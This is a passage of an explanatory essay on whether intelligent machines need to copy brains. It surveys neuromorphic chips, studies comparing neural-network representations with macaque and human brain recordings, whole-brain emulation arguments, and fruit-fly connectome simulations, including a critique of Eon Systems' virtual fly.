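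Some robots now have a similar division. In 2025 the company Figure announced Helix, a controller in which a large model interprets the scene seven to nine times a second and a small one adjusts the body 200 times a second. This is limited evidence for Zador and colleagues, because control engineers have long put fast feedback loops inside slow ones. Large calculations take time, and a robot that starts to fall must be corrected quickly. Both of Helix's models are also ordinary networks.

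General methods are making progress here as well. The company Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that π0.5, a transformer trained on robot data, pictures and text, could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. It was slow and made mistakes that few children would make. The gap is still large enough that borrowing ideas from animals might well be the quickest way to close it, but nobody has built a brain-inspired robot that clearly outperforms conventional ones at a broad range of household tasks.

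### Energy and spiking chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's sparing use of spikes by having units communicate only when something happens. In 2022 Zador and colleagues admitted that these chips had no "killer application". The chips used less energy than ordinary ones but were hard to train and much less useful.

Results since then are promising but small in scale. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model adapted to an Intel chip designed for spiking networks. In preliminary tests, the model produced text up to three times as fast as a transformer on a small graphics chip and used half the energy. It had 370 million weights, while GPT-3 has more than 400 times as many.

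*SpikingBrain* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes much larger models from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. One with 7 billion weights began to answer a 4-million-token input more than 100 times as fast as a conventional model. But the researchers made it by converting Qwen2.5, an existing transformer, so most of its knowledge came from ordinary training. Much of the speed came from a form of attention that takes less computation and doesn't need spikes. The researchers ran the model on graphics chips, so they estimated the energy savings from spiking rather than measuring them.

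Ordinary chips have become harder to beat on energy use. Olin-Ammentorp divides the brain's 20 watts by a speaking rate of 200 words a minute and gets 6 joules per word. Language models on current chips often use less, because they serve many people at once and so share the energy needed to fetch the weights from memory. If fetching the weights takes 10 joules and each person's calculation takes 0.1, serving one user takes 10.1 joules per token, while serving 100 users takes 0.2 joules per token for each.

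A robot that runs its own AI usually has only one user, relies on a battery, and may need to learn from what it has just encountered. Olin-Ammentorp therefore argues that brain-inspired engineers should stop trying to make multiplication more efficient, which the chip industry already does well, and work on cheap memory close to the processor and on learning in place. These advances could put capable AI into machines that can't depend on a data centre. Building the first intelligent machine doesn't require them, as long as someone is willing to pay for the electricity.

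## Do trained networks come to resemble brains without being designed to?

A network can become brain-like without anyone intending it. Engineers choose its layout and training data, but training sets the weights, which determine what each unit responds to. The result might resemble what evolution and experience have produced in animals, even if the engineers knew no neuroscience. Researchers call this convergence, and many expect more of it as networks improve.

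The claim that trained networks come to resemble brains is about representations, the patterns of activity that stand for what a system sees or reads. A network with brain-like representations could still run on silicon and learn by backpropagation. But if convergence is real, the first intelligent machines will have more in common with brains than we would expect from tracing where AI's ideas came from.

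### Why different systems might find the same solution

Suppose a brain and a network both have to recognise a cup from any angle and in any light. Comparing pixels won't work, because the image changes completely as the cup turns. Both systems have to pick out properties that stay the same, such as the rim and the handle, and there may be few good ways to do that. A system that also has to grasp the cup and guess its purpose has even fewer options. This fits Block's point that a more demanding job may allow fewer designs.

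The essay *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?* points out that brains and many AI systems are much smaller and simpler than the world around them. They can't keep a separate unit for every object, so they have to exploit regularities.

In an early demonstration in 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a program to describe small patches of nature photographs using as few active units as possible. Its units came to respond to edges at particular angles and places, much like the simple cells Hubel and Wiesel had found in cats. Nobody had programmed the units to detect edges, which are just an efficient way to describe photographs.

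The same task can also have several solutions. Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People went by shape about 96% of the time, while a standard convolutional network that recognised ordinary photographs well did so only about 22% of the time. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani and colleagues, 2023) later reported that a far larger model, trained on billions of images, went by shape 87% of the time. Perhaps the solutions that people don't use stop working only when a network is trained on sufficiently varied images.

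Some apparent convergence comes from the designers' choices rather than from the task a network is trained on. Many mammals have grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as the animal moves around. In 2018 a DeepMind team reported that similar units appeared in a network it had trained to keep track of its position. *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) describes training thousands of such networks. Most learned to track position, but grids almost never appeared unless the researchers chose a particular format for the network's output.

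### How researchers score the resemblance

A network's units don't match neurons one to one, so researchers look for a formula that translates between them. They show the same pictures to an animal and a network, and record the neurons' responses and the activity of the units in one layer. For each neuron they then fit:

predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are the activities of the network's units for one picture. The researchers choose the weights that best reproduce the neuron's recorded responses and leave the network itself unchanged. They allow only weighting and adding because a flexible enough formula could work out the neuron's response from the raw pixels, and they would then learn nothing about the network from its success.

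Researchers test the fit on pictures they did not use for fitting. Otherwise, a layer with more units than pictures could match the recordings perfectly, including their noise. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes a common procedure. Researchers fit the weights on 90% of the pictures, predict the responses to the other 10%, and repeat this ten times with a different split each time. They calculate the correlation r between predicted and recorded responses for each neuron and report the median.

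Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because a neuron responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same picture. Researchers estimate the highest possible correlation, or noise ceiling, by repeating pictures and checking how well the responses agree. One common form of neural predictivity is:

score = (r ÷ noise ceiling)²

Squaring the corrected correlation gives the share of the explainable variation that a model explains. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) uses recordings from two macaques, with median ceilings of 0.71 and 0.83. A raw correlation of 0.5 would give a corrected score of about 50% at the first ceiling but only 36% at the second. Some researchers don't square the result, so scores from different papers aren't always comparable.

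Researchers also have to decide which recordings are good enough to use. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* reports that about 70% of 1,718 recording sites in monkeys responded to speech more consistently than chance would predict. Many were barely above chance, so the researchers analysed only the 404 best. A high score may therefore apply only to the most reliable neurons, not the whole region.

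### The case for convergence

The modern case that trained networks come to resemble brains began with *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014), which compared many networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region that helps the animals recognise objects. Networks that were better at recognising objects also predicted the neurons' responses better. The best network explained about half of the explainable variation in those responses, although its designers had optimised it to recognise objects, not to match neurons. But its layered, convolutional layout was based on the visual system, so only part of the resemblance could count as convergence.

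Language models were a better test, since brain research had little influence on the design of transformers. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 language models with recordings of brain activity from people who read or listened to language. Models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting brain activity. In one set of scans, the best models explained nearly all the variation that could be explained given the noise in the data.

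In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that capable networks are all moving towards one shared representation of reality, whatever data they learn from. Pictures and sentences would then be different projections of the same world, like the shadows in Plato's cave. They tested this on about 1,000 captioned pictures. For each one, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. Better language models agreed more with vision models. The highest agreement was well above the 0.01 expected by chance, but it was still only about 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether this reflected weak alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise.

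In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), Raugel and colleagues at Meta trained versions of one vision transformer that differed in size, amount of training and type of image. The largest versions, trained longest on everyday photographs, resembled human brain activity most. Versions trained on satellite pictures or images of cells resembled it less. The networks also matched early visual areas first and needed far more training to match areas towards the front of the brain. Since the basic design stayed the same, the changes in resemblance during training must have come from learning.

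*A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space captures the neural basis of natural language processing in everyday conversations* (Goldstein et al., 2025) reports one of the most realistic tests for language, using about 100 hours of everyday conversation. Goldstein and colleagues recorded brain activity from electrodes implanted in four epilepsy patients. They predicted this activity using Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and tested the predictions on hours of conversation they hadn't used for fitting. Whisper's representations of sound predicted activity better in areas that handle speech, while its representations of words did better in areas that handle language.

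The broadest recent evidence comes from *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, which reduces the responses of each of 162 vision models to 50 dimensions and identifies which dimensions recur in other models. The recurring dimensions mostly describe high-level properties of objects and appear across different designs, training goals and image collections. Models with more of these dimensions tended to better predict the responses of IT neurons in two macaques, with a correlation of 0.74 across the models.

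We would expect these networks to agree if the world itself favoured certain representations. They might also agree partly because they all learned from photographs taken by people, who tended to put whole objects in the middle of the frame. Their convergence would then depend on human choices as well as on the world.

### Predicting the network from the neurons

All these scores measure how well the network's features predict the brain's activity. Suppose a model has 100 independent features of equal strength, and the recorded neurons track 20 of them and nothing else. A weighted sum of the model's features can reproduce every neuron's activity exactly, so the model scores 100%. If the features are predicted from the neurons instead, the 20 shared features are fully predictable and the other 80 not at all, so the average score is 20%. A model can therefore get a perfect score even when four-fifths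 of its features have no counterpart in the recordings.

If the neurons also track 20 features that the model lacks, the model explains only half of their activity:

| What is compared with the neurons | Features it has | Features the neurons track | Features shared | Neurons predicted | Its features predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 100 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| Model | 100 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 20% |
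| Another animal | 40 | 40 | 40 | 100% | 100% |

In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) ran this test with macaque IT neurons. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic pictures of ten kinds of object, including bears, faces, chairs and planes, against varied backgrounds. Another 300 pictures showed the same kinds of object as outlines, drawings or artistic variations.

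High-scoring models explained about 50% of the variation in the neurons' activity, but many of them contained units whose activity couldn't be predicted from the neurons. The recordings might have been too noisy or covered too few neurons, so Muzellec and Kar tried predicting one monkey's neurons from another's. This worked equally well in both directions, which suggests that the limits of the recordings don't explain the models' unpredictable units.

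The comparison between monkeys can miss rare features, because electrodes record only a tiny sample of the millions of neurons in IT. If only a few neurons carry a feature, the recordings from both monkeys will probably miss it, and it will seem absent from the brain. Brain regions other than IT might also represent the feature. The study gives good evidence that certain features account for much more of the models' activity than of IT's, and weaker evidence that the brain lacks those features altogether.

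In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) found the same asymmetry in other recordings, using 168 recording sites and 3,200 images. They applied the same noise correction in both directions, because unreliable neurons could otherwise seem worse at predicting the network than they were. Their network had learned without labels, by matching altered copies of the same photograph. The asymmetry is especially large in this type of network, and the neurons explained only 12% of the activity of its units.

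They then changed how the network spread its activity over different dimensions. Engineers can rank the dimensions by how much of the variation each accounts for, and in many networks the shares fall off roughly as:

share of dimension i ∝ 1/i^α

With α at 0.5, the tenth dimension accounts for about a third as much as the first. With α at 1, it accounts for a tenth. Kostousov and colleagues added a penalty during training that pushed α up, so the network concentrated its activity in fewer dimensions. The reverse score rose to 29%. To combine the two directions they used an index that Muzellec and Kar had introduced:

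index = 2 × forward × reverse ÷ (forward + reverse)

The index rose from about 20% to 31%. Putting the published figures back into the formula implies that the forward score fell from about 60% to 33%, a loss that Kostousov and colleagues call modest. Both forward scores are rough, because the published figures are rounded and summarise several networks. Still, some of the new symmetry seems to have come from the network predicting neurons less well, so removing surplus features evidently doesn't supply the missing ones.

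Better performance doesn't reliably make networks more like brains either. In 2014 the networks that recognised objects better also predicted IT better, but *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023) reports the opposite trend among later networks. Muzellec's talk *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar* reports that making models larger, or optimising them for a single task, raised the forward score but lowered the reverse score. Training models for several goals that matter to an animal's behaviour improved both scores. That fits the argument that the more a network has to do, the fewer solutions will work. Labelling photographs may be too narrow a task to lead a network to the brain's solution.

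Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* describes a project in which researchers trained a large model on recordings from macaque neurons, then shrank it to about a thousandth of its size. The small version predicted activity in the visual cortex better than any large system. This suggests that most of a large vision network is unnecessary for predicting those neurons. Because the model was trained on neural recordings, it isn't an example of a network coming to resemble a brain without being designed to.

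### What else can produce a high score?

A network can score well for uninteresting reasons. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the recordings behind the 2021 language study, concentrating on scans of people who had read short passages. Brain scans change slowly, so neighbouring sentences produce similar signals. Earlier researchers had assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, so a test sentence often came right beside one used to fit the formula. A simple feature that recorded only how close sentences were in time outperformed the language models.

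Feghhi and colleagues then kept neighbouring sentences together and looked at a 2021 result that even transformers with random weights predicted brain activity fairly well. They found that the random networks explained nothing beyond what a sentence's length and its position in the passage already explained, although some people had taken the 2021 result as a sign that the transformer design was itself brain-like. Longer sentences give a reader more to process and also produce different numbers in an untrained network, so a formula can link those numbers to brain activity.

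Once the researchers had replaced each pronoun with what it referred to, the same two features and fixed word meanings accounted for most of the trained models' score. Sentence structure and the sense of a word in context added only a little. This greatly weakens the claim that language models had explained nearly everything in those scans. Goldstein and colleagues avoided the problem of neighbouring sentences by testing on separate conversations, though simple features of speech could still explain part of their result.

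*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reports that attention heads, the attention calculations that a transformer runs in parallel, tended to match the brain better when the model received information about word order. Models that read from left to right had low brain scores without that information. The better match could reflect a real similarity, since word order changes what a sentence means, or it could be the sentence-position effect again. A brain score alone can't distinguish the two.

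*Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) tests how well vision models and language models predict the brain responses of four people and six macaques to 1,000 captioned photographs. The pure language models received only the captions, yet they predicted responses in high-level visual areas well in both species. Macaques have no language, so language can't explain why a language model matches their visual cortex. A believer in convergence would say that captions and visual neurons both reflect what is in the picture. A sceptic would reply that any model able to tell pictures of animals from pictures of kitchens would score well. They could both be right, so a good score may not show that a model and a brain use similar methods.

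The test conditions are also usually easy. Researchers often fit and test a formula on the same kind of picture, and *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* notes that nobody knew how far the predictions extend to other kinds. The animals usually just look at the pictures. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compares 38 models with IT recordings from two monkeys, using the same 1,320 images while the monkeys either watched passively or had to tell objects apart. The models matched the recordings less closely when the monkeys were working, although the researchers had expected the opposite because the models were built to recognise objects.

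A stricter approach uses another brain as the standard. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes calling a model brain-like only if its activity is at least as close to an animal's as another animal's is. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) suggests finding the type of formula that best converts one animal's brain activity into another's, then applying it between model and animal in both directions to test whether the model matches animals as well as they match each other.

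In at least one comparison, current models resemble human brains much less than human brains resemble one another. The human brain has regions that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes, and networks contain units with similar preferences. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* compares which pictures produce similar responses in each. The patterns of similarity were closely matched from person to person. The best model's correlation with people was lower than the correlation between people by 0.43 for faces, 0.62 for bodies and 0.75 for scenes.

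### Do the brain-like parts do the work?

A network could contain brain-like activity that it hardly uses. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* by removing parts of 17 language models with 3 billion to 72 billion weights.

The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 25 participants looked at seven icons arranged in a pattern such as AAABAAA and chose the missing eighth (here, B) from four options. Electrodes on the participants' scalps recorded brain activity (EEG) while a camera tracked their eye movements. For each of the eight patterns, the researchers averaged the recordings from the front of the head into one waveform covering the 0.6 seconds after the eyes settled on an icon. They then measured how much the shapes of the two waveforms differed for each of the 28 possible pairs of patterns.

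The language models received the same kind of puzzle in words or symbols, after three solved examples. The researchers gave each attention head two scores:

- Its brain score was high if the pairs of patterns that produced different outputs in the head also produced different signals in people.
- Its importance score came from prompts with a scrambled pattern. The researchers inserted the output that the head gives for intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

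How brain-like a head was had almost no relation to how important it was. The correlation between the two scores averaged 0.017, where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical ranking, and it was no higher than 0.077 in any model.

The researchers then switched off heads in order of each score and compared the damage with the damage from switching off the same number at random. They also ranked the heads by how well each one represented the abstract pattern, whatever language or symbols it appeared in.

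| Heads switched off first | Largest average loss of accuracy beyond random removal | Share of heads off at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Most important to the answer | 42.6 percentage points | 12.5% |
| Best at representing the pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Most like human brain activity | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The brain-like heads contributed somewhat to the models' performance, since removing them hurt it more than removing random heads did in 15 of the 17 models. But it took about twice as many to do less than a third of the damage.

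One group of attention heads focused on the odd one out, such as the B in AAABAAA. People tended to look there too, and the match held in all 17 models. But in Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, switching off the 800 heads that best fitted this description reduced accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while switching off 800 random heads typically reduced it to below 50%. Pinier and colleagues suggest that this behaviour may be a by-product of how transformers work, since the softmax step forces every head to attend to something even when its output hardly matters.

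The human data are limited to 28 numbers from one set of electrodes, averaged over a group, and the signal may reflect looking as much as reasoning. When one head is removed, another may compensate, which would make a useful head look unimportant. Pinier and colleagues also cite two studies with contrary findings. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, found units that respond specifically to language and were important to the model and more brain-like than random units. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When language models lose their mind*, found that models trained to match the brain less well became worse at language tasks.

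These results are compatible if brain-like representations help with understanding language in general but help less with the particular steps of solving a puzzle. They also fit what York's researchers found in vision, where the model units whose activity could be predicted from IT neurons were better at predicting people's behaviour. Predicting what people will do includes predicting their mistakes, and a model can get the right answer in a way no person would.

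### From shared representations to shared mechanisms

Even if a network's activity perfectly predicted a brain's, and the reverse, that would establish only that the two carry the same information in a form that a weighted sum can translate. A sundial's shadow and a clock's hour hand can also be predicted from each other on sunny days, because both follow the time of day, although the sundial has no moving parts and the clock is full of gears. In Marr's terms, the network and the brain would share a representation but not necessarily the procedure that produces or uses it, let alone the physical parts.

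Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) compared the corrections that backpropagation sends through a network with activity in the human brain. Some brain activity matched, but not in the order or locations that a biological version of backpropagation would produce. They conclude that brains and deep networks may represent similar things but probably learn them in fundamentally different ways.

To find out whether two systems work alike, researchers have to interfere with them. The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues of prediction scores in general that explaining a mechanism requires changing its parts and seeing which predictions survive. *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, 2019) reports a successful example. The researchers used a network to design unnatural pictures that it predicted would drive particular neurons in a monkey's visual cortex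 unusually hard. Many of the neurons did respond more strongly than they had to any natural picture. A network that captured only superficial regularities of photographs would probably have failed this test.

But good prediction doesn't guarantee this kind of control. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* gives a mathematical account of why a formula that predicts neurons well can be poor at choosing pictures to control them. Fitting determines some combinations of weights much less reliably than others, and a picture designed to exploit the unreliable ones may not affect the real neuron. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) finds that models with equal prediction scores can respond very differently to small, targeted changes in a picture. Only models trained to resist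 deceptive changes responded in a brain-like way.

Researchers can also look for pictures for which rival models predict different brain responses, then test which model predicts the actual responses better. Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) describes a review of this method, which is useful because very different models can otherwise fit the same data about equally well. If a network kept outperforming its rivals on these tests, and reacted to damage as a brain does, the case that it shares the brain's mechanism would be much stronger.

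Even if brains and trained networks had different mechanisms, shared representations would suggest that the world and the task determine much of what an intelligent system has to represent, somewhat as the law of momentum determines what any flying machine has to do. Engineers would then have even less reason to copy a brain, because training alone would produce the useful similarities. But the machine would also be less alien than the comparison between a spacecraft and a fruit fly suggests. So far the convergence is partial. Good vision models account for roughly half of what the recorded neurons do, and many of the models' features have no known counterpart in those neurons.

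## Is copying a brain necessary to build an intelligent machine?

Trained networks match brains only in part. Anyone who thinks the missing part is essential to intelligence has a reason to copy a brain outright. Arguments about doing so tend to run three claims together:

- **Necessity:** nobody can build an intelligent machine without copying a brain.
- **Sufficiency:** an accurate enough copy of a human brain would be an intelligent machine.
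- **Priority:** the first intelligent machine will be a copied brain.

The spacecraft comparison suggests that a very different mechanism could do the job, which would make copying a brain unnecessary. It has no bearing on whether copying would be enough, because an exact copy of a fly could fly whether or not rockets exist. It bears only indirectly on which approach will succeed first. If other routes exist, one may be shorter than copying, but we would have to compare them to find out.

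If every intelligent machine had to be a copy of a brain, the first one would have to be a copy too. A single intelligent machine built some other way would disprove both claims, but it would not show whether copying a brain is enough to produce an intelligent machine.

### Copying without understanding

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his ideas about nanotechnology, argued early on in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that copying a brain would be enough to build an intelligent machine. He said people could simulate a brain's neurons without any new insight into thought, just as they can photocopy a page without reading it. They would need to know how the brain's parts behave, and he expected molecular technology to help them find out. Because electronic signals are much faster than nerve signals, he thought an electronic brain might run about a million times as fast as a living one.

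The economist Robin Hanson compares emulating a brain to moving old software to a new computer. A programmer who can't make sense of a decades-old program can write an emulator, which makes the new machine respond to each instruction as the old one did, so the program runs unchanged. The programmer has to understand the old machine's instructions, perhaps a few hundred of them, but not the program itself. In a brain, the equivalent would be understanding how each type of cell and synapse behaves.

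Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of machines that surpass people, set out the argument in premises:

1. The human brain is a machine, meaning that its parts interact according to laws.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be artificial intelligence of at least human level.

Chalmers defines emulation as simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to replicate its approximate patterns of behaviour. If intelligence is a matter of behaviour, his third premise, that emulating the brain would produce AI, follows almost automatically.

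The physicist Roger Penrose challenges the second premise because he thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could build a machine that exploits the same processes. Artificial intelligence would then still be possible, but emulation would lose most of its appeal, which was running a brain as ordinary software.

Chalmers's argument depends mostly on its second premise. He supports it by arguing that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that biologists keep getting better at understanding living machines. His timescale is centuries, so his argument could be sound even if emulation arrived long after other kinds of AI.

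### The 2008 roadmap

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, set out a three-stage roadmap for copying a brain in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). In scanning, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them under a microscope. In translation, software traces each neuron through the images, finds its synapses and estimates how they behave. In simulation, a computer runs the resulting model, connected to a real or virtual body.

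The computing power required depends on how much detail the model includes. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated it in FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers:

| What a model of the human brain represents | FLOP per second |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical activity along each neuron's branches | 10²² |
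| Concentrations of chemicals in each part of a neuron | 10²⁵ |
| Concentrations of proteins as well | 10²⁶ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

When Sandberg and Bostrom polled experts at a workshop, most thought that emulating a brain would require a level of detail somewhere between modeling individual spikes and modeling chemical concentrations. The most detailed model in that range needs ten million times as much computing power as the least detailed.

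The workshop also agreed that scanning would have to resolve blocks of tissue measuring 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. A human brain of 1.4 litres contains about 1.1 × 10²¹ such blocks. At one byte per block, the images would fill about a billion one-terabyte disks.

Chalmers' argument from physics provides little practical help, as the bottom row of the table shows. El Capitan, the world's fastest supercomputer in 2025, manages about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and simulating every molecule in a brain would take more than five trillion trillion such machines. Emulation is therefore feasible only if modellers can leave out most of the molecular detail. This requires what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that at some level of description, finer details matter only through their overall effect. They did not claim to know which level that is.

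### Which details matter?

The most serious objection to copying a brain without understanding it is that nobody has a list of which features a copy must preserve. Drexler's copier reproduces a page without reading it, but its designers knew that readers care about the dark marks and not the texture of the paper.

Hanson's comparison with software has the same gap. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay that distinguishes emulation from looser kinds of simulation, gives the example of playing a Nintendo 64 game on a laptop. The game behaves as it did on the original console because the emulator recreates the logic of the console's processor, memory and graphics. Recreating the logic is enough because engineers designed the console so that games depended only on that logic and not on the temperature of the chips, whereas nobody designed brains to keep their logic separate from their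 chemistry.

In 1986, biologists published the wiring of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Forty years later, no emulation reproduces everything the worm does. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) cite recordings in which the worm's wiring alone poorly predicted how activity spread from neuron to neuron. They take this as a sign that signals travelling outside the synapses matter.

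A wiring map leaves out how readily each neuron fires, how strongly each synapse acts, and how hunger, hormones or recent experience change these properties. A person delirious with a high fever has nearly the same wiring as a week earlier, but may be unable to hold a conversation. So someone copying a brain must get more than the wiring right, even if they want only a competent machine and don't care whose memories it has.

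A reader of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argued that networks tolerate a lot of error, since artificial networks keep working after engineers delete or round off many weights, and biological networks evolved to operate in noisier conditions. Another reader answered that such errors are mostly independent. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 equally strong inputs, and a copy gets each strength wrong by a random 10% or so. The errors largely cancel, and the total is off by about 10% ÷ √10,000, or 0.1%. If the copy instead makes every input 10% too strong, nothing cancels and the total is also 10% too strong.

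The second reader used LSD to illustrate systematic error. The reader estimated that perhaps one microgram of a typical dose reaches the brain. This is about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ molecules, or fewer than 20 for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, yet it changes perception profoundly. A modeller who misjudged one type of receptor could introduce an equally small error throughout the model.

The first reader replied that LSD also affects small groups of neurons in a dish, so researchers could catch that kind of mistake without checking a whole brain. This is the best answer to the objection, because it means researchers can find out which details matter through a series of experiments. But the reader also concedes that Drexler's copiers need to understand a lot about neurons, if not about thought. Simulating small brains is the natural way to find out how much they need to understand.

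### Simulating a fruit fly's brain

In October 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published the connectome, or wiring map, of an adult female fruit fly's brain. It contains 139,255 neurons. Shiu and colleagues used an earlier release of the map to build a deliberately simple model of 127,400 neurons, in which each neuron's voltage v follows the rule:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) ÷ 20 milliseconds

Here v_rest is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts and g is the input from other neurons, which fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. When a neuron spikes, g in each neuron it contacts rises by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, or falls by the same amount if the synapse is inhibitory. A neuron that reaches −45 millivolts spikes and returns to rest. A single spike can therefore make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through about 160 synapses, so most firing depends on many spikes adding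 up.

The 0.275 was the only number the researchers were free to adjust. They took the number of synapses from the map, the sign of each synapse from software that predicts a neuron's neurotransmitter from its appearance, and the rest from earlier work.

When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to a motor neuron that helps lift the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real wiring but in only 1 of 100 runs with randomly shuffled connection strengths, so the response evidently depended on the fly's particular wiring.

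They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was right about 101 of the 106, or 95%. This was an easy test, because most types caused no movement, and a model that always predicted none would have been right about 92 of them, or 87%. Across all 164 predictions the researchers could test, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% with these 106 excluded.

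Some of the model's mistakes probably come from what it leaves out. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but the model doesn't predict this. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third that drives feeding. The researchers suspect that in a living fly, Phantom silences the second neuron, which lets the third fire. In the model, every neuron is silent until something stimulates it, so inhibiting the second neuron has no effect. The model also gets a neuron called Usnea wrong. Usnea seems to depend on a neuropeptide, a type of signalling molecule that the model doesn't include. The model also can't learn, because its connections never change.

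Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, dealt with missing details in another way. Their model covers 64 types of cell that help the fly see motion, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The map provided the wiring but not how quickly each cell responds or how strong a single synapse is. They assumed that cells of the same type behave alike, which reduced these unknowns to 734 numbers. They then set these numbers by using backpropagation to train the network to detect movement in film clips.

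The researchers had used no recordings of neural activity to train the networks, so they could test them against 26 published studies. Some cells respond to light getting brighter and others to it getting dimmer. Taken together, the ten best networks correctly predicted this preference for all 32 cell types in which experimenters had measured it. They also identified the cells that first detect the direction of movement.

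The networks needed both the full wiring and training. Networks with the full wiring but random values for the unknowns predicted preferences for light and dark well but responses to direction poorly. Trained networks with only a coarse map of which cell types connect also did badly.

This success doesn't fit Drexler's argument well. The researchers filled the gaps in the map by assuming that the circuit exists to detect motion, an assumption at the top level of Marr's scheme, which covers what a system computes and why. They therefore had to understand something about the circuit in order to copy it. The method works for motion detection because people can say precisely what that is. Nobody can do the same for the task of an entire human brain, so anyone emulating one would probably have to fill the gaps using recordings of living neurons.

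### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to clean its antennae and ate. A simulation of a fly's brain flickered beside it. Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, wrote in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" (Andregg, 2026).

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, explains what drove the body. Eon connected the two 2024 models to NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual fly body with 87 joints, and exchanged signals between brain and body every 15 milliseconds:

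1. An event in the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. Activity spreads through Shiu and colleagues' model of the brain.
3. Eon's software reads a handful of output neurons. One sets walking speed, two steer, and others trigger grooming or feeding.
4. Separate controllers, which developers had trained to imitate real flies, move the legs and other parts.

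The simulated brain therefore supplied something like "faster" or "turn left" to controllers that could already make the body walk. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord, turn such commands into leg movements. Eon simulated none of these neurons. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could have replaced the entire connectome and produced much the same video. The script would make the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk.

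Eon acknowledges most of this in its own explanation. It calls the visual system's activity "decorative" because it barely affected what the fly did, and says the team chose by hand how strongly brain activity should influence movement. It also says the result doesn't prove that wiring alone can reproduce a fly's behaviour.

The 91% appears to come from an earlier paper by Shiu and colleagues, where it is the share of tested predictions that were correct. Most of those predictions were about which neurons make a fly extend its proboscis. The figure doesn't measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

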